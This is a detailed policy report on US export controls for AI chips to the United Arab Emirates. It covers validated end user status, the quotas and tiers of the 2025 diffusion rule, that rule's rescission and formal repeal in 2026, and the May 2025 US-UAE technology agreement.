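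Successful applicants would receive a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions. BIS's examples of conditions included barring people who worked for countries or organisations of concern and limiting the computing power sold to them. The operator would have to report twice a year which controlled items it held, when they had arrived, how it was using its computing power and who its customers were.

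These reports addressed both dangers BIS had described in 2023, diversion and remote access. Inspectors can detect diversion by checking an inventory against the machines in the building. Because an inventory cannot reveal remote access, BIS also wanted customer lists and descriptions of use. The value of this customer information would depend on the operator's honesty and its ability to identify customers using front companies.

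The status also let BIS deal directly with the company receiving the chips. Under an ordinary licence, BIS usually dealt with the exporter that had applied. A validated end user, even a foreign company, certified its own compliance and accepted conditions itself. It could move chips only between its own approved sites and could not pass them to another company in the same country.

BIS expected the rule to lead to only ten applications. A data centre that was refused could still apply for ordinary licences. When the rule came out, the published list of validated end users contained only companies in China and India, so Emirati data centres could apply to the programme but could not yet receive chips through it.

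### What BIS had licensed by January 2025

The clearest example of a UAE licence in this period was for a data centre run by Microsoft. One of the unnamed sources who described the licence to Axios in December 2024 said BIS had approved it that September. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment, and Axios could not confirm the make or type of chip.

Axios' sources said that Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone on the Entity List. The restriction covered the Chinese government, staff of any organisation headquartered in China and anyone physically in China, so it must have been meant to stop remote access as well as entry to a building in the UAE. The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

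These conditions addressed the 2023 rule's gap on remote access. The ban on training resembled G42's promise to Microsoft, but Microsoft now owed the duty to BIS, which could revoke the licence if Microsoft gave such a customer access.

Microsoft is the only company to have given a total for the period. It says it was one of the few companies to secure licences for the UAE under the Biden administration, and that these let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips there. The actual number of chips was smaller because the total included the more powerful H100 and H200. If Microsoft converted them by total processing performance, the total is equivalent to about 6,800 H100s.

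That figure only approximates what BIS licensed. Microsoft did not give delivery dates, so some chips may have arrived after January 2025 under Biden-era licences. The licences may also have allowed more chips than Microsoft shipped. "One of the few" implies that other companies received licences too, but there is no public total for them.

Neither Microsoft nor Axios described a licence for a data centre run by G42. In December 2024 G42 was training models, including its Arabic and English model Jais, with the American chipmaker Cerebras in US data centres, so it did not need to bring any chips to the UAE for that work.

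## Country quotas in the January 2025 diffusion rule

For much of 2024, Emirati companies could not tell how many AI chips the US government counted as a "large" shipment. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It gave the UAE a default quota equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027 and offered the country and its companies several ways to get more.

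The Trump administration withdrew the rule just before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, so exporters never had to comply with the quotas. Even so, *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the rule among the policies that shaped the context for later AI deals between the United States and the Gulf states.

### A worldwide licence requirement and three tiers

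The 2023 rule had required licences for chips going to China and more than 40 other countries, and the diffusion rule extended that requirement to every destination. BIS eased the requirement according to where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters. Lawyers and analysts called the resulting groups "tiers".

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could keep receiving chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet conditions such as not passing the chips to companies based elsewhere. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

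Everywhere else, including the UAE, was in the middle tier. BIS would review licence applications for these countries with a presumption of approval until the country had used up its quota, and then with a policy of denial. A company's home country mattered as well as the chips' destination, so G42, which was headquartered in Abu Dhabi, could not have used the first tier's exemption for a data centre in France.

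Emirati buyers had needed licences since 2023, so for them the main change was the limit on quantity.

BIS also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. The control covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. No existing model met that threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A US company could store a covered model's weights in its own data centre in the UAE under strict security, but an application to send them to G42 would face a presumption of denial.

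### Why a defence partner was in the middle tier

BIS put the UAE in the middle tier less than four months after the country became a Major Defense Partner. This time the placement depended on a new list of first-tier countries, not on the UAE's place on the missile list, D:4. BIS gave two criteria for the new list. A country's government had to have measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

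Neither criterion includes military cooperation. India, the only other Major Defense Partner, was also in the middle tier, as were Israel and NATO member Poland. BIS did not publish its assessments of individual countries, so its reasons for leaving the UAE out of the top tier can only be inferred.

The second criterion was probably the harder one for the UAE to meet. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a visit to the country in late 2024 by American scholars, including the paper's four authors. Emirati officials told them that they were separating from China in AI but wanted to keep their wider economic ties. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023 by the UAE's own estimate. The state-owned telecoms company e& had signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered work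 on its networks and data centres. As of 2021, e& also owned 40% of Khazna, the developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. Even if G42 had cut its ties completely, US officials could doubt that the rest of the country's technology sector had done so.

The evidence is weaker on the first criterion. The UAE's role as a trade hub made it a plausible route for diverted goods, but BIS cited no diversion of chips from the country.

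Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they accepted the security reasons for export controls but were frustrated with how the US applied them and classified the UAE. The group visited before BIS announced the tiers, so the officials must have meant the older classification.

### The default quota

BIS set the quota at 790 million TPP, its measure of computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota comes to

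$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The White House used the same figure in its fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The quota was a single total for 2025 to 2027, not an annual allowance. All buyers in the UAE that lacked a separate status from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would share it, whether they were Emirati companies, universities or foreign firms. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives 1 January 2025 as the start of the count, so the chips Microsoft had already installed would not count toward the quota. Chips that broke or left the country would stop counting.

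BIS planned to publish a running total of what it had licensed for each country. Exporters had to submit a purchase order with each application, and licences would generally last one year instead of four. These terms would have made it hard for one buyer to reserve a large part of a country's quota without using it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the quota in total processing performance (TPP), so it covered fewer of the newer, more powerful chips. In its 2026 rule on sales to China, BIS listed AMD's MI325X with a TPP below 21,000. At 21,000 each, the quota would cover about 37,600 chips. Nvidia's B200, which was just coming onto the market in January 2025, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. The quota would cover about 22,000 B200s.

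The buyers would get the same total computing power either way. The quota hurt them because it stayed fixed for three years while leading AI companies elsewhere built ever larger clusters.

### Ways to get more

The UAE government could have doubled the quota by committing to protect the chips in line with US security interests. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the doubled quota, 1.58 billion TPP, at roughly 100,000 high-end chips. BIS would keep a public list of countries that had given adequate assurances. The list was empty when the rule came out, so the principles the UAE had endorsed at the White House in September 2024 were evidently not enough.

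#### Validated status for an Emirati company

An Emirati company could get far more by becoming a "national validated end user", a new version of the data-centre status that BIS had created the previous autumn. The Carnegie Endowment named G42 as a company that might apply. Its chips would not count towards the country's quota, and it would have a limit of its own that rose every quarter until 2027:

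| Date | Limit for each company in each country (TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| End of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

These limits apply to the total number of chips a company has installed, not the number it adds each quarter. Several companies could qualify in one country, and each would get the full limit.

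BIS chose the limits to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models. The limit for early 2026 is 1.9 billion TPP, or 120,000 H100s. If BIS applied that lag evenly, it must have estimated that the largest clusters of early 2025 were about that size. This is close to the 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly raised money to buy.

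To qualify, G42 would have had to meet many of the demands US officials had made privately in 2023 and 2024. The company, its parent and its subsidiaries had to be free of ties to restricted military and intelligence bodies. They had to follow the US limits on investing in Chinese technology and stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. They also had to report almost all Chinese ownership or lending. Former employees of China's government, armed forces or intelligence services could not have unescorted access to the data centre.

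Other conditions went further than anything published about the Microsoft agreement. The applicant had to explain how it would show that its chips were still in the UAE. BIS suggested timing how long signals took to reach secure servers nearby, since signals from another country would take longer. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year.

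G42 had a reasonable case that it had removed its Chinese equipment. One of its representatives told the CSIS group that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines. G42's security would have needed more work. G42 and Microsoft described the controls at the data centre the group toured as typical of US commercial practice, which is generally less demanding than FedRAMP High.

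G42's record on surveillance might also have been a problem. BIS required a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to respect them, and prohibited using the chips for unlawful surveillance. Large parts of the Emirati company DarkMatter had reportedly become part of G42 after a 2019 scandal over spying on journalists and activists.

The rule is inconsistent about whether the UAE government would have had to take part. In one passage, US officials "may" seek assurances from the applicant's government, but another passage requires an arrangement between the two governments. G42's application would probably have had to wait for such an arrangement, since the memorandum the two presidents ordered in September was still unwritten.

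Validated companies also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in any middle-tier country, unless they meant to publish its weights. An Emirati company also could not keep the weights of a closed model that powerful in its own data centre in the UAE. It could run published models and less powerful closed ones, and rent out computing power for running models. It could therefore have sold AI services to the region on a large scale, but it would have needed permission to train a closed model in the UAE that rivalled the best American ones.

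#### Space in an American company's allowance

Cloud companies based in the first tier could apply to be "universal validated end users". This status would let a company such as Microsoft build data centres in most of the world under a single approval, and its chips would not count towards any country's quota. ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* illustrated the advantage with Microsoft's plans in the UAE, where every shipment had needed its own licence before the rule.

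The company could place no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and no more than 25% in all of them together. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

The number of chips a company could install in the UAE would therefore depend on its size. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could install 70,000 there, and one with about 714,000 would have a 7% limit equal to the default quota. The chips Microsoft says it installed in the UAE under Biden-era licences were equivalent to about 6,800 H100s, which is 7% of 97,000. Microsoft had far more than 97,000 worldwide, so it had room to expand in the UAE.

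Several American companies could each have used their 7% in the UAE. But each could have used its full 7% in only three middle-tier countries under the 25% limit, so the UAE would have had to compete with countries such as India, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. The American companies would also have owned the chips and rented time on them to Emirati customers.

#### Small orders

A licence exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that these chips did not count towards the national limit. BIS applied the allowance to the ultimate parent company, so G42 could not have multiplied it by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips also had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor.

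The UAE's eligibility was not entirely clear. The exception's terms ruled out only Macau and the arms-embargo countries, but another part of the rule omitted it from the list of exceptions that exporters could use to send these chips to D:4 countries such as the UAE. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, because BIS's explanation described the exception as open to all destinations outside Macau and the embargoed group.

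The table below compares the five routes, using the H100 and the newer B200:

| Route | Who could use it | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default quota | All other buyers in the UAE, together | 50,000 through 2027 | 22,000 |
| Doubled quota | The same buyers, if the UAE gave assurances | 100,000 through 2027 | 44,000 |
| National validated status | Each approved company | 320,000 by 2027 | 141,000 |
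| Universal validated status | Each approved US or allied company | 70,000 for every million it owns | 31,000 for every million H100s' worth |
| Small orders | Each parent company | 1,700 a year | 750 a year |

### How the limits compared with the UAE's plans

The default quota was small compared with what Emirati leaders wanted. G42 told the CSIS group that it hoped to build 10 to 100 times more data-centre capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided for. G42 did not give a number of chips, but 10 to 100 times the 6,800 H100 equivalents Microsoft had installed would be 68,000 to 680,000. The agreement probably allowed for more than Microsoft had installed, so the true range may be higher.

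Even the low figure exceeds the default quota for the whole country. The doubled quota would have covered the low figure, but the high figure is more than twice what a single validated company could have held in 2027.

The UAE could have afforded to fill its default quota. xAI reportedly raised $6 billion for its 100,000 H100s, and at that price the quota would have cost the UAE $3 billion. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped found, expected to manage $100 billion. Lawfare later estimated that total Emirati spending on AI was probably in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and described US chips as critical to the country's plans.

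The UAE might have come closer to its goals by combining the routes. With a doubled quota, one validated Emirati company and one American company that had a million H100s, it could have reached about 490,000 H100s by 2027. A second validated Emirati company would have raised that to 810,000. The rule therefore set no firm national ceiling, but every large increase depended on a decision in Washington about a particular government or company.

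Even these totals were modest by the standards of the leading American companies. xAI announced plans in December 2024 to expand its cluster to a million chips. If it had done so by 2027, its lead over a validated Emirati company would have exceeded the single generation BIS intended.

### The administration's case

The Biden administration wanted to keep the most powerful computing in the United States and close partner countries, and to make access elsewhere depend on security. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule was meant to keep the most advanced AI "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries", according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

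BIS argued that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Training such models takes large clusters of chips, so officials could influence where companies developed the models by controlling where the chips went. Earlier rules had tried to stop even small numbers of chips from reaching China. With the quotas, BIS instead looked at whether friendlier countries were receiving enough chips to train a frontier model.

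The quotas also addressed a commercial incentive to build abroad. Cloud companies tend to build where power is cheap, construction is easy and governments offer money, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that such places may not share US priorities and may be hard to insulate from Beijing. The UAE could offer abundant energy, fast construction and capital, so without a limit, American companies might have moved much of their capacity to the Gulf. The White House wrote that the United States must not "offshore" AI technology.

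The White House also wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails", and the validated-user routes served that aim. A company that wanted more than its share of the default quota would have to remove Chinese equipment, open its records to US officials and protect its data centres to an American standard. Washington had negotiated such terms with G42 over many months. Under the rule, any company in a middle-tier country could read the terms in advance and decide whether to accept them in return for the chips.

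The two aims conflicted in the UAE's case. The country's most prominent AI company had already given up Chinese partners to get American chips. A limit that kept it a generation behind regardless of its conduct reduced the reward for that choice.

### Objections and replies

On the day the rule came out, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, wrote that the administration had drafted it in secret, that it would do nothing for US security, and that it covered technology already common in gaming computers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, complained that officials had rushed it out days before a change of president without proper consultation.

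The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered the concern about gaming by extending the existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to nearly the whole world, so shops in Dubai could still sell the fastest gaming cards. Its answer on consultation was weaker, because the year of study it described was mainly with other government departments and intelligence agencies. It gave companies 120 days to comment before they had to comply, and Raimondo told reporters she expected the next administration might make changes as a result. BIS's docket showed 67 comments by 16 May.

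Before BIS published the final text, the American cloud company Oracle argued through Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, that the limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. According to CSIS, the administration was betting that foreign governments would accept the conditions because American technology was better and China could not yet supply a comparable package on a large scale. G42's earlier decision to remove Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips supported the administration's view. But G42 had made that decision in the hope of a growing supply, and it might have responded differently to a fixed limit.

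Microsoft accepted more of the rule than Nvidia or Oracle did. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, supported the security standards for data centres but asked the Trump administration to drop the limits on quantity for middle-tier countries, naming the UAE as one of them. He argued that customers there would hesitate to depend on American suppliers if they could not be sure of getting enough computing power in future. The Biden administration had partly addressed this concern with the universal status, which took an American company's chips out of the national quota. But the 7% limit remained, and customers could not know how much of it a company would use in their country.

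Governments in the middle tier objected to their classification. Poland protested, and on 13 January two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had put ten of the EU's 27 members in the first tier and 17 in the middle, although goods move freely between them.

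The White House anticipated such complaints by stressing how much middle-tier countries could still buy. It said the default quota would let American technology serve foreign governments, hospitals and local businesses. Officials could also point to the doubled quota for governments that gave assurances, and to BIS's plan to review the quotas every year. These points did not explain why Spain was in the first tier and Poland was not.

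The UAE's complaint was less about status, which had concerned Europe, than about the future of an industry it was spending heavily to build. In a CSIS paper on the rule, Harithas (2025) warned that rich middle-tier states would resent being kept a generation behind and might form their own bloc. The Emirati government instead pledged in early 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, although Lawfare noted that it was unclear whether the pledge would bring the UAE more chips.

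On 20 January, the day Biden left office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which raised a further objection to the quotas. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argued that R1 had sharply lowered the barrier to spreading AI worldwide, only a week after Washington had tried to control that spread. If developers could make a strong model with fewer chips, a quota based on cluster size would be less reliable at keeping a country one generation behind. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so anyone in Abu Dhabi could download the model.

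The officials who designed the rule had no chance to respond to this while in government, but they had already allowed for part of it. BIS exempted models with published weights because it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to divert them. It judged that published models were then behind the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power. R1 narrowed that gap, but large clusters were still valuable, and companies also need them to serve many users at once. The UAE's demand for chips did not fall after R1 appeared.

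The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but wanted a lower limit on small orders, because smugglers could set up several front companies and buy 1,700 H100s through each. BIS had anticipated this problem by counting orders against the ultimate parent company and requiring a signed statement from the buyer. Those measures would have stopped an established group such as G42 from splitting its orders, but not a smuggler willing to lie about who owned a company. Anthropic also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

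The rule would have increased the workload at BIS, which expected about 800 more submissions, four times its estimate for the 2023 rule. ChinaTalk reported that the rule's designers knew the bureau was short of money and had problems with licensing, and that approving large cloud companies once could reduce the number of licences. BIS would then have had to check customer lists, chip inventories and security reports from data centres around the world. Whether it could manage this was never tested, because in May it told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

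## What the May 2025 rescission removed and what it left in force

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, two days before exporters had to start complying with it. But the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters still needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, as they had since 2023.

### Announcing, declining to enforce and repealing

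In its press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS announced the rescission and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS put off the repeal itself, saying only that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement "in the future".

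When BIS announces a rescission, it is only telling companies what it intends to do. If BIS decides not to enforce a requirement, it will not pursue companies for ignoring it, but the requirement remains and officials can start enforcing it again. To remove the requirement, BIS has to amend the EAR by publishing a new rule in the Federal Register.

The diffusion rule was already part of the EAR, so it needed repealing, which a press release could not do. BIS had issued it as an "interim final rule", according to the Federal Register, so it took effect before the bureau had considered public comments, although the compliance date for most of it was still in the future. The rule had made the licence requirement for the most powerful chips worldwide, in a new paragraph that the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) identified as § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A).

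Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) both said that BIS had "initiated" the rescission. BIS updated its press release within three days, and the updated version uses "announced".

### The reasons and the promised replacement

BIS said it was rescinding the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, and because it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

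Neither reason in the press release fits the UAE especially well. Exporters to the UAE already needed licences, so much of the new paperwork would have fallen on sales to other places. The diffusion rule also did not demote the UAE in the way it demoted Poland or Malaysia, whose buyers had generally been able to import the chips without a licence. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters to Poland and Malaysia could again sell without licences, but exporters to the UAE still needed them. The UAE objected to the rule's limit on the quantity of chips, which the press release did not mention.

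Kessler said the administration would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. He did not say which countries were trusted or what they would have to do. Baker McKenzie noted that BIS gave no timetable for the replacement or indication of its contents.

Many people expected deals between governments to replace the tiers. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reported speculation that the administration would include chips in its trade negotiations with individual countries, which might let countries outside the top tier get better access. In June, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* linked the expected approach to the agreements the administration had reportedly negotiated in Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

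Negotiating separate deals would be a large change in method. The diffusion rule offered every middle-tier government the same doubled quota in return for security assurances. In separate deals, Washington could offer one country far more chips than its neighbour and ask for different things in return, including some unrelated to chip security. The US and the UAE announced their agreement two days after the rescission.

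### What changed for buyers in the UAE

BIS said in its July 2026 Federal Register notice on the UAE that it was enforcing the worldwide requirement only in the country groups covered by the 2023 rule and for companies, wherever located, with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargo country such as China. Those country groups included the UAE until that month.

The table shows how the text and the practice differed for a large order of H100s between May 2025 and July 2026:

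| Buyer | The text of the EAR | What BIS enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati company in the UAE | Licence, subject to a quota | Licence, with no quota |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, subject to a quota | No licence |
| Chinese company's branch in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Japanese company in Japan | No licence, if it certified that it would meet conditions | No licence |

For Emirati companies, the rescission removed the national cap on chips but left the licence requirement in force. Under the diffusion rule, officials would have had to start refusing ordinary applications once the UAE had used up its allocation of 50,000 H100s. Now they could approve an order of any size, but they could also delay one indefinitely, as they had in 2024.

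The company also lost some certainty. BIS had published the limits and security conditions for approved buyers in the diffusion rule. After it abandoned the rule, the terms for a very large order depended on what officials in Washington would accept.

The press release also left unclear how officials should judge applications. Kessler's instruction was to enforcement officials, who investigate violations, and not to the licensing officials who would have applied the quota by turning down applications. The press release included no replacement review policy for licensing officials. BIS later described its decision as covering the diffusion rule's "new compliance requirements", so licensing officials probably went back to the 2023 presumption of approval for most Emirati buyers.

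The status of the rule's permissions, such as the exception for orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year, is less clear than that of its prohibitions. BIS can decline to enforce a prohibition, but an exporter relying on an exception needs to know that it is still valid. The exception for small orders stayed in the text, but the press release did not mention it. An exporter sending a small order to Abu Dhabi would have been safer applying for a licence.

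### The guidance on Chinese chips, Chinese models and diversion

BIS issued three guidance documents on the day of the rescission, explaining how it interpreted existing rules. They created no new licence requirements, but the law firm Steptoe took them as a sign that the administration would interpret the older controls broadly and enforce them aggressively. The firm saw a change of strategy on AI exports, not a "broad retreat" from controlling them.

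One document warned companies against using advanced Chinese AI chips, including certain models of Huawei's Ascend. It relied on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars people from dealing in an item when they know that someone has broken US export rules in connection with it. "Dealing" includes buying, selling, storing, lending and using the item. BIS reasoned that Chinese designers had probably used American software or technology, or that the factories had used equipment derived from it, probably without the necessary licences. On that reading, a data centre in Abu Dhabi could break US law by running a Huawei chip that had never entered the United States. Possible penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

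The Biden administration had pressed G42 to give up Chinese hardware as a condition for getting American chips. The new guidance applied to everyone, including Emirati companies that had agreed to no such condition. For example, the state-owned telecoms company e& had an agreement with Huawei that covered data centres. But the guidance concerned AI chips, so it gave e& no reason to remove Huawei's ordinary network equipment.

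A second document concerned American chips used to train AI models for Chinese companies. BIS said that an exporter might need a licence to supply a data centre if it knew that the data centre would train models for a company headquartered in China, and that Americans might need one to help with the work. These requirements applied only to models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But "knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier could not protect itself by avoiding questions. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule.

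This partly addressed the problem of remote access at Emirati data centres. It gave suppliers a reason to ask who would rent the machines, but it did not forbid data centres from renting them to Chinese firms for commercial work.

The remaining document listed eleven warning signs that a buyer might be planning to divert chips, and checks that exporters should make on new customers and data centres. It shifted more of the work of detecting diversion to exporters. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* said the day's measures meant more checking for companies and more room to work with countries that the diffusion rule would have limited.

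### Confusion over the text left behind

BIS left the diffusion rule in the regulations, which made it difficult to tell which older controls had survived. A year later, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the position as uncertain. The main dispute was about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

The 2023 licence requirement for sales to these subsidiaries, such as those in Malaysia, originally had its own paragraph in the EAR. The diffusion rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS then said it would not enforce the diffusion rule, exporters had reason to ask whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

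BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that the requirement still applied because it was older than the diffusion rule. BIS had stopped enforcing only the part that depended on the destination, and it still enforced that part when the buyer was Chinese-owned or from another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres acting in good faith could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". A supplementary answer of 17 June, in BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), confirmed that the guidance covered both the chips and computers containing them.

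BIS presented this as a clarification. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described it as closing a gap that might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences, but also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed. BIS's legal argument is reasonable, but the agency had moved the requirement into a rule that it then publicly disowned, and it took a year to explain the result.

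This dispute had little bearing on the UAE, because exporters needed a licence for every buyer there. A Chinese company's Abu Dhabi branch therefore could not have used the supposed gap. The dispute mattered in countries such as Malaysia, where a buyer's Chinese ownership was the only reason an exporter would need a licence.

The leftover text became important for the UAE in July 2026, when BIS moved the country to A:5 and so out of the area where it was enforcing the worldwide requirement. BIS wrote that it would "continue enforcing" the requirement in the UAE, except for recipients it had approved. The requirement already covered the H100, but the diffusion rule had never extended it to the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b, so BIS had to amend the EAR to add the UAE by name for those chips. The Trump administration was therefore controlling the most powerful chips in the UAE under a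 provision of the Biden rule whose rescission it had announced 14 months earlier.

### The formal repeal in November 2026

BIS repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It wrote that the repeal formalised the rescission announced in May 2025 and that the rule "has never been enforced". According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had directed the work and written the new rule.

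The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) also lists the country quotas, the small-order exception and the validated end user framework for data centres as removed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept some of the diffusion rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its "foreign direct product" rule for advanced chips.

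This is the closest thing so far to the replacement promised in 2025, and it has no tiers or quotas. BIS restored the older license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The UAE is not among the five and is no longer in D:4. But BIS described the five-country requirement as an addition to "the current license requirements", which suggests it meant to keep requiring licenses for Emirati buyers it had not approved.

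The new rule also deals with remote access, which BIS had identified as a gap in 2023. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 BIS advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargo country. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

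The control applies to data centres in the UAE. It probably covers those of approved companies such as G42 and Microsoft, because it is in Part 744 of the EAR, and BIS had said in July that its approval of UAE recipients did not override that part's licence requirements. Any operator that was already providing that much computing power to a Chinese company must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

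## The May 2025 agreement between the two governments

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, the United States and the UAE agreed in Abu Dhabi to cooperate on AI and to build a very large data-centre campus there. Journalists reported that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, far more than the quota under the diffusion rule. Neither government published that figure. The agreement did not authorise any exports, so suppliers still needed licences, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington did not announce a first delivery until May 2026.

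### What the governments published

The official text is the US Commerce Department's four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) also issued under the same title. The governments agreed to establish a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and to protect critical technologies under "a set of joint commitments", which the text does not list. The United States would support closer cooperation on technology, including a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that would form part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster and meet US security standards. The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and would set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the plan and check progress. The text does not mention chips or export licences.

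The four paragraphs are probably not the whole agreement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, signed a document "intended to manage GPU exports, security, and access to technology", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S. & U.A.E Ambassadors Detail Outcomes and Encourage Momentum*. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI. The White House also described Emirati commitments that do not appear in the four paragraphs.

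G42 would build the campus on ten square miles and run it with several American companies, according to the Commerce Department's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (US Commerce Department, 2025). The department wrote that the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

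President Trump came closest to officially promising chips. On 16 May he said the two countries had agreed on "a path" for the UAE to buy American companies' top AI chips, and called this "a very big contract", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE, US agree on path for Abu Dhabi to buy advanced AI* (2025). He did not say how many chips. The written statements from the White House and the Commerce Department did not mention greater access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

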